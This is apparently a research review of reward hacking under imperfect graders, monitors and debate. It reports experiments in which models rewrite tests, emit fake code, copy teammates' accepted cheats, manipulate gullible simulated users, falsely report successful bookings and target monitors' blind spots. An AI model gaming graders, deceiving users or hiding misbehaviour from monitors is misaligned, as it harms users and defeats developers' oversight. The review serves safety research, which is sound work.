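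Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward, because training on them could teach a system to hide bad behaviour instead of abandoning it. Without the penalty, every violation in the example earns its full 0.3, so training would favour more violations. But it would no longer favour subtle ones in particular, so the monitor would remain a better source of information about what the agent does.

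An incentive analysis identifies which behaviour earns the most reward, but not whether a given training run will find it. Baum's conclusions also depend on violations earning more reward than honest work after penalties. If every violation the agent could discover earned less, the same analysis would favour compliance. Experiments are needed to show how often these conditions hold for real agents.

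### Average harm and irreversible harm

Developers could tolerate some profitable violations if later training corrected them before they did much damage. In the low-stakes setting of *low stakes alignment*, the loss from each decision is the difference between the outcome of the system's choice and the outcome of an aligned system's choice, assuming aligned behaviour from then on. The goal is for the total loss to grow only with the square root of the number of decisions. Christiano argues that this is achievable by drawing on online learning, in which a learner makes decisions in sequence and adjusts after each one.

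For convex problems, whose loss surface is bowl-shaped, standard training methods guarantee such a bound. If each decision can lose at most $1, retraining is immediate, and the constant in the bound is 1, then the total loss is at most $100 after 10,000 decisions, an average of 1 cent per decision, and at most $1,000 after a million, an average of a tenth of a cent. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so no such proof covers it. Christiano still expects a similar bound, partly because anything that keeps training from finding the best system also limits the aligned system used for comparison.

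The argument doesn't require developers to foresee every situation. When the agent meets a new kind of case, it may behave badly for a while, but developers can collect data on that case and retrain the agent. This works only if AI systems can't corrupt the training process or seize resources in the meantime.

The argument fails for rare disasters, even when the average loss is the same. An agent that loses $1 once in every hundred decisions and one that loses $1 million once in every hundred million both lose an average of one cent per decision. Over a million decisions, the first agent makes about 10,000 mistakes that can be used to train it. The second has a 99% chance of making none, which leaves training nothing to correct, and if the disaster does happen, retraining can't undo it.

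Shah and colleagues call the need to prepare without clear evidence an "evidence dilemma". They assume that capabilities improve without large sudden jumps, which would let developers test their precautions on weaker systems first. They also propose defences that don't rely on training having worked. Developers would treat the AI system like an untrusted insider, restrict its access, and monitor what it does.

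They are more optimistic about mistakes in which a system causes harm unknowingly. For these they recommend staged deployment, separate checks on the safety of actions, and keeping systems out of situations with extreme stakes. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.

That optimism is less justified for an agent whose training has favoured a monitor's blind spots. If an agent attempts a disastrous action once in a million decisions and the monitor independently misses one such action in a thousand, a disaster gets through once in a billion decisions. If the agent still attempts the action at that rate, but only in cases that the monitor misses, a disaster gets through once in a million decisions, as often as it would without the monitor.

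### Debate before a judge who is sometimes wrong

Debate is a proposal for getting reliable verdicts on questions that are too hard for a judge to answer alone. Two AI systems argue before the judge, and training rewards the winner. In one version, one debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Alice breaks the statement down into simpler claims, and Bob chooses one to attack. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer.

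This greatly reduces the checking people must do. If every claim rests on ten simpler ones, six rounds lead to a million possible questions, and the debate needs an answer to only one of them. But this also means a single human error can decide the debate. If people would get 0.1% of the million questions wrong, 1,000 of their answers would be wrong. When Alice defends a true statement that depends on all of its supporting claims, Bob needs to find only one wrong answer that counts against it. Alice can similarly defend a false statement by relying on claims that people wrongly accept.

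Asking the same question again doesn't correct a systematic error, so a reliable procedure has to reach its conclusion through different questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to require this. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones.

The proposal also lets Bob choose a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever a person answers a marked question during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives errors on any such fraction of questions.

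The rule protects against false statements because Bob can mark the questions that people get wrong and correct their answers, so Alice can't win by exploiting human mistakes. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so a true statement loses if its defence depends on one narrow set of questions. The protocol therefore accepts fewer false statements but rejects more true ones. Marking a question is like appealing a verdict, except that Bob can dictate the new answer.

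Real debaters have limited ability, and Irving is not confident about how much of the result holds for them. They can use only marking rules they can describe efficiently, and a rule covering every possible question would be far too large to write down. To work around this, Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. For each question to a person, the developers restore Cliff from the saved state and ask whether to mark the question. They also test Cliff on random questions from μ. If ε is 1%, Cliff should mark no more than about 10 in 1,000.

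Cliff would need to work out a great deal before knowing where the debate will lead. Irving suggests that developers might build the marking rule gradually during the debate, but doesn't yet know how, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same questions.

### Which questions the error rate describes

The choice of μ is a more basic difficulty. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters end up asking them. Training could concentrate debates on strange questions that people almost never face otherwise, in which case a low error rate on ordinary questions would not ensure a low error rate in the debates.

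Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If every question in the debates comes from that 1%, people are wrong every time. If no question is more than B times as common in the debates as it ordinarily is, the error rate in the debates is at most B%. When B is 10, people are still right at least 90% of the time, but when B is 100, they could be wrong every time.

Measuring Bob's limit against ordinary questions doesn't restore a useful guarantee. If the strange questions together make up less than 1% of ordinary ones, Bob can mark them all. He could then overwrite every human answer in the debate, and Alice could not prove anything that depends on those answers.

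Alternatively, developers can measure the limit on human error against the questions that debaters ask. They can observe this distribution by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. But people would have to be reliable on the questions that training has selected, and further training could change the selection. Irving stresses that the limit is still an assumption whichever distribution developers choose.

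In a comment on the proposal, the computer scientist Wei Dai asks how anyone could choose ε when many important questions have no known answers to check people's judgments against. Irving offers two partial solutions. For some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which help developers estimate the error rate if they know μ. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the system can guard against while still doing useful work, and people's true error rate could be higher.

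Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that the proposal needs a more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and those mistakes may be mostly random, but manipulation can produce predictable mistakes in a chosen direction. A debater might therefore raise the error rate by how it argues as well as by which question it chooses.

Dai's other objection is that very few arguments may survive Bob's power to overwrite answers. Dai imagines replacing the human judge with an oracle that correctly determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a particular program stops but can't prove it without the oracle. If μ weights all programs equally, only a tiny fraction of the total is relevant to her claim, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer. Alice then loses even though her claim is true and the oracle makes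 no mistakes.

Dai asks whether Bob gets to choose the marking rule after seeing the claim. Bob appears to, because the question comes first in Irving's procedure with Cliff. Irving's reply doesn't address the oracle example. Choosing a μ concentrated on programs relevant to the claim would leave Bob less room to overwrite answers. But if a human judge replaced the oracle, developers would then need evidence that people are reliable on that narrow set of questions.

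## Training experiments on how wrong rewards spread

In theory, random errors mostly slow a learner down, while a trick that the grader always accepts can take over the learner's output. Egashira and colleagues tested both predictions by adding errors to an otherwise perfect grader. The task was arithmetic on three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the right answer, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the reward.

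They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four attempts at each. Both models started at about 20% accuracy, and training with the perfect grader raised this to about 90%. The table gives their accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Errors added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
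| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack that symbol | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
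| Accepts any answer within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy lags behind that of the run with the perfect grader but ends up close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stops well short of that level. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero.

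Random grader errors delayed learning. Qwen lost only 3.4 points even when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its right answers. That loss is large for a delay, but a training run of fixed length can end before a slowed model catches up.

Systematic rejections also delayed learning until the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. The grader that rejects correct answers in English at first rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language. Accuracy then rose in both models. They could avoid rejection only because there was another way to give a correct answer. If a grader rejects every answer to some type of question, a model can't learn to answer that type from the grader's rewards.

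Systematic false acceptances caused the lasting damage. When the grader accepted approximate answers, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 the grader was accepting almost every answer. All four attempts at a question then usually earned the same reward, so learning stalled.

The keyword "python" had a worse effect. The models stopped doing the arithmetic and learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented number in place of the program's output. After this collapse, Qwen found the right answer to only 4.0% of questions when given 16 attempts at each. The plateau in the "Certainly" run had made right answers less frequent, but Qwen still found one for 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect grader.

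### Why some triggers do more harm than others

Both keywords earned full reward every time, so the difference comes from what accompanied them. "Certainly" usually opened an ordinary worked solution, while "python" came with fake code. Conditional advantage measures this as the average advantage that outputs containing a given phrase would get from a perfect grader. Suppose half the attempts at each question are right, so that a right answer gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If three of every four outputs containing a phrase are right, its conditional advantage is +0.5.

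To test the idea, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 models, each with a grader that accepted a different three-token phrase. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the outputs before training. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase the grader accepts | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
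| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompany correct work led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they became more frequent as the model learned the arithmetic. Phrases that accompany mistakes caused a collapse only if they were common at the start. "Reason step by" appeared when the model repeated its instructions instead of answering, and training reinforced this until the model did little else. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model learned to answer correctly without it. A bad habit seems to take over only if it earns enough reward before the model gets good at the task.

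The harm therefore depends on the starting model as well as the grader. A version of Qwen that its developers had already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the same faulty grader did not harm it. The harm also depends on how easily the model can produce the trigger. When the grader accepted wrong answers of a certain length, most runs showed only a delay, because the models had trouble hitting that length reliably.

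The effect also depended on how consistently the grader made the error. When it accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and learned almost as well as with the perfect grader. So catching a trick half the time can be enough to stop training from reinforcing it, at least when honest work soon succeeds more than half the time.

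Egashira and colleagues also halved the tolerance of the grader that accepted approximate answers, so that it accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. The new grader made strictly fewer mistakes but, surprisingly, led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Suppose the right answer is 1,000. If the grader accepts anything from 900 to 1,100, a model that makes small errors in both directions is safest aiming at 1,000. If it accepts only 1,000 to 1,100, the safest target is 1,050, and the model learns to overestimate. A developer who chose between the two graders by error rate before training would have picked the more harmful one.

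The three outcomes recurred with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. But the study covers only one arithmetic task, with errors that the researchers designed, and real graders may have several faults that interact. When the grader had two faults, rejecting English answers and accepting "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

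AI judges with natural weaknesses have caused similar collapses. Gupta and Joshi cite *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. They also cite experiments by Li in which five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether a model found the error depended partly on chance.

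### Random errors in code and mathematics

Studies seem to disagree about how much harm random errors do. *Rate or Fate?* tested its theory on Qwen2.5-3B with 10,239 Python problems, using five runs per setting. The model began at 12.8% accuracy and reached 20.8% after 1,410 steps with correct verdicts. With J at 0.7 it reached 18.6%, which is 73% of that gain and fits the prediction that J sets the speed of learning. With J at 0 it reached 13.4%, and with J at −0.1 it fell to 0.2%.

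At a J of 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when the grader rejected 70% of right programs but only 14.6% when it accepted 70% of wrong ones. The theory can account for this difference, because the speed of learning depends on J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.19 with the false negatives and 0.44 with the false positives. Learning should therefore be about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives, and the measured gain was 1.8 times as large. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy rewards would eventually catch up with the clean run.

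Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark and scored each program by the share of its tests that it passed. They inverted the test results for randomly chosen groups, each containing all 16 attempts at a problem. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the average score late in training by less than one point from 89.0, and inverting 30% lowered it by two points. Inverting 40% lowered the best score by 8 points, and inverting 50% lowered it by 30.

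*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites this work as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise, but the work's current version gives no such threshold. At 20% noise, its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all scores come from the same 90 validation problems.

Inverting whole groups is also an unusually mild error. It reverses every advantage in the group, so with 10% noise, nine groups push the model the right way for every one that pushes it equally hard the wrong way. If all 16 programs in a group fail every test, inverting the results gives them all full marks, and the model learns nothing from that group. Inverting programs' results individually at the same rate would give at least one of those 16 full marks about 81% of the time, and a single program with full marks can dominate the update.

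The results agree with this reasoning. With 10% noise, inverting whole groups lowered Qwen's best score from 90.0 to 89.1, while inverting individual programs lowered it to 86.4 and inverting individual test results to 85.4. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern. Most of these comparisons are based on only one or two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4 early in training and then fell to 65.2, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges had high recall, accepting over 90% of what was correct, but the smaller one had lower precision: a larger share of what it accepted was wrong.

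The current version of the paper says that its data do not establish that developers should prefer precision to recall. A judge's precision depends on how many correct outputs there are to accept, so a judge that trains a worse model will also have lower precision. Each judge graded only the outputs of the model it was training, and nobody compared the two judges on the same outputs.

A separate experiment with 25 combinations of error rates can't settle the question either. For each group of programs, it used one random draw to determine whether to turn every pass into a failure, and another to determine whether to turn every failure into a pass. If only one of these changes occurs, all the programs get the same score and the model learns nothing about correctness. If both occur, the scores are inverted. With rates of 30% and 5%, the scores stay intact in 66.5% of groups, become identical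 in 32% and are inverted in 1.5%. These percentages are the same whichever rate is the false positive rate, so the design can't separate the effects of false positives and false negatives.

In mathematics, the results depend heavily on the model and the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions and still saw Qwen2.5-7B rise from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

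According to the same survey, independent flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. That study used a KL penalty, which can make random errors lower the final accuracy. It also left out clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change the model. Restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so the set-up may explain part of the drop.

### Errors that repeat on particular questions

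In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Plesner and colleagues, but they studied a different error. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the answer key with a model's wrong answers. Final accuracy fell as they replaced more answers, and replacing all of them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 9.0 points.

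A wrong answer key causes the same grading error every time the question comes up, so the errors never average out. The grader rejects every right answer to that question, so the false negative rate is 1 and J is minus the false positive rate. If the model already tends to give the key's wrong answer, training can reinforce it. The theory of random errors therefore predicts that the model will get worse on that question, even if the grader is right about most others.

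Such data also need careful checking. In Zhu and Kang's set of supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% turned out to be right, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Researchers who missed these errors would train partly on good data and underestimate the harm.

Still, a loss of 9 points is much smaller than the collapse that "python" caused. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to whether the model can trigger the error. A keyword can earn reward on any question, whereas a wrong answer to one question earns nothing on the next. This distinction resolves most of the apparent conflict between the studies, though it doesn't explain why Llama collapsed under random flips that Qwen tolerated.

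Test suites make the same kind of repeated error when they accept a particular wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems, with five runs using the original tests (about three per problem) and five using a replacement set of about 105 tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 other problems, scored with the larger test sets, the model trained on the original tests was 0.20 points behind. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit set before data collection. However, neither kind of training improved accuracy on these problems by more than about 3 points, so there was little improvement for the errors to reduce.

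The false positives did no harm even though they often had the strongest possible influence on an update. In 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. The models still did not develop a habit of making these mistakes. False positives made up a steady share of all rewards throughout training, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. For the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another.

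Sampling 16 programs per problem before training was enough to predict where false positives would occur. On problems where this check had found leaks, 45.9% of rewards went to false positives, compared with 2.1% elsewhere. A review of all 2,821 false positives found that only 48% of the programs were wrong. Many of the others had failed the larger test set because of faults in its tests.

On the problems the early check had flagged, two other small models also produced many wrong programs that the original tests accepted. All three models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find patterns in the errors that these did not.

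### Hacking inherited from another model's data

A false positive can affect models beyond the run that produced it if developers train another model on accepted outputs. This is common in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a few of those outputs are hacks.

Their task gives the model some numbers and asks for an expression that equals a target, using each number once. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, by changing the target, or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers kept a separate copy of the original problem, so they always knew whether the model had solved it.

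The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the task. For those six, they added a distillation stage before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were hacks that the faulty test had let through.

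After distillation, all six models still almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, the hacking rate in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%, and it exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Distillation had made hacking just common enough to occur during reinforcement learning and be rewarded. Qwen2.5-7B also copied its teacher's method of rewriting the test, whereas a model that had discovered hacking by itself changed the target number.

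A control experiment ties the hacking to those few examples. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the same training on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems.

The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. In a further test, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time after training on 2,000 examples that included 100 hacks. The same model had cheated less than 20% of the time after training on 15,599 examples that included nearly twice as many hacks.

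The habit also carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. On HumanEval the model copied expected answers into its code instead of rewriting the test, so it had learned something more general than a single way of cheating. An AI monitor judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

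All these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, most came from the Qwen family, and the hacks were obvious edits made in a single turn. The experiment also depends on letting the model edit its own test, which developers can prevent.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Wrong verdicts can also spread without training if agents see which of their teammates' work the grader accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, so it accepted code written to fit the faulty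 test and rejected honest work.

Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the check had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. In a separate experiment, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1.

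The high starting rate of 44% in that experiment was probably caused by a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A description of how the grader worked could therefore prompt an agent to cheat without seeing another agent do so first.

The verdict accounted for only part of the spread. When agents saw the same kind of cheat with no verdict and no explanation of the check, 54 of 84 copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission and learn a working method from any cheat they see. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

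Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' work but no verdicts. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. The planted cheat may not explain all of the rise, because seeing honest teammates fail could also lead agents to cheat. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final rate was 12% instead of 30%.

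The effect faded quickly once agents could no longer see the example. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. This result may not hold for other models from the same company or for other tasks. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test, and most began with a cheat that the researcher had planted.

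The models' weights never changed, so these agents carried nothing into later conversations except what someone saved. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a shared memory or a training set. In *Countdown-Code*, fewer than 200 hacks among 15,599 examples were enough to change what two models later learned, which gives developers a reason to check accepted work before training on it.

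## Experiments on whether agents seek out a grader's mistakes

Suppose a coding agent is trained with tests that rarely check how programs handle time zones. Its score rises, but after training it often gets time zones wrong. This could have happened in at least three ways, and the rising score doesn't show which.

One possible explanation is chance discovery, in which the agent sometimes made the mistake before training, the tests let it through, and training made it more common. Another is that the agent learned a cue. It now works carelessly on calendar tasks, because careless work passes there, and carefully on other tasks. A third is that the agent may reason about the grader. On an unfamiliar task, it might guess that the tests ignore time zones and skip that part of the work, even though it had never been rewarded for doing so.

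Each explanation predicts a different experimental result. If the agent discovers errors only by chance, researchers should be able to use how often the untrained model makes each error and how often the grader accepts it to predict which errors will spread. If the agent learned a cue, changing only the cue should change its behaviour. If it reasons about the grader, changing only its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour, without any new rewards. More than one explanation can apply, since an agent may learn a cue from successes it first reached by chance.

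Asking an agent whether it seeks out a grader's mistakes is a poor substitute for these experiments. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Some described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

### Errors found by chance

The clearest test of chance discovery comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. They studied 14 kinds of junk answer that can fool such judges, such as a lone "{", and calculated what they call the exposure of each trick before training began:

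exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Each training step had 256 responses. A trick that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time therefore has an exposure of 3.1, or about three undeserved rewards per step. A trick that appears in 1% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. If agents discover tricks by chance, the first trick should spread first, even though the second fools the judge more often.

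The untrained model used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to a preliminary round of fine-tuning, in amounts that did not depend on how easily each one fooled the judge. A trick then spread in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to spread was the one with the highest exposure. Picking the trick that fooled the judge most often would have predicted the first to spread in 6 of those runs, and picking the most common trick would have done so in only 2. Six further runs each compared a more common trick with one that the judge accepted more often, and exposure predicted the winner in all six.

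No trick with an exposure below 1.92 spread in the main runs. The control runs, which had no added tricks, showed no exploitation in 300 steps. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, as expected from the payoff condition for doubtful work.

The study also shows why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model will exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers correctly, and another graded 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

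Exposure stopped being a good predictor once the first trick had spread. In four of the runs with two tricks, the more common but less reliable trick spread first. In three of these, the more reliable one had replaced it by step 300. When nearly every response uses the same trick, the average reward in a group rises to about that trick's acceptance rate, so only something the judge accepts more often can earn a positive advantage. In the fourth run, the more reliable trick had already disappeared from the model's responses, so the first one stayed. Selection among existing habits is enough to produce a move from a fairly good trick to a better one, though the move might look like a deliberate search for the judge's weakest point.

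### Planted biases in rubric judges

Junk answers are an extreme case. Judges that score open-ended writing against a rubric usually have milder biases, and it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better writing or a bias. To separate the two, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 to any response with a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. They recorded the score with and without the bonus.

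Wang and colleagues tested each bias on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, using the model Qwen3-4B. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It never learned to exploit the bonus for blessings when following instructions, or the bonus for the format when answering health questions. They suspect that the model came across these features too rarely in those settings.

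The timing depended on whether the feature tended to accompany good work. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful responses have the feature more often than unsuccessful ones and below 1 if they have it less often. On the instruction-following task:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
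|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Specific format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The three exploited biases on health questions followed the same order, with odds ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 and starting points at steps 68, 91 and 460. This fits the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which phrases that accompanied correct work became more common as the model improved. Six runs can establish only a correlation, but it is the one expected if agents find the grader's mistakes by chance. Honest training makes some features more common, and the grader then gives those features more undeserved bonuses.

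The damage depended on the planted bias. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, while training with a bonus for particular words still improved it slightly, to 44.4.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In these experiments one judge graded every response, so the model had no reason to behave differently from case to case. In an earlier study, where chatbots did have such a reason, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

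In one setting, users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Most gave good ratings to responsible advice, but a "gameable" minority gave them to encouragement. The chatbot could read a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

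To show the effect of the cue, Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbot two descriptions that were almost identical except for the user's character. It encouraged the gullible user and advised the independent one properly. The chatbot still targeted gullible users even when the researchers removed the statement that they were gullible and left other differences in place.

Chance discovery must have played a part here too. The original chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had been through safety training and almost never behaved this way, and the training method found new behaviour only by random sampling. But chance discovery would not have led the chatbot to target certain users without a cue to identify them. Encouraging everyone would have earned bad ratings from 98% of users, so the highest reward went to a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart.

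The experiment is weaker evidence that the chatbot reasoned about its ratings. When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write private notes before answering, the notes almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and caution that such notes may not reflect how the chatbot reaches its answers.

Targeting also makes the problem harder to find. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. In a separate setting where the ticket-booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

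No real people took part in the study. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. But it does see the question, and could in principle learn which topics its graders handle badly.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A trick can spread, and a cue can work, without the model having any idea of a grader. The remaining explanation is reward-seeking, which researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, designed an experiment to measure. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

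Whether an agent seeks out a grader's mistakes is hard to observe directly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same way as one that tries to do what the developers want. Their behavior differs only if the models believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

The obvious approach is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models often treat such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because that was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning, in four steps:

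1. They chose a pair of coding habits with no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop.
2. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
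3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what graders and users like, never how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour for the copies to imitate.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them

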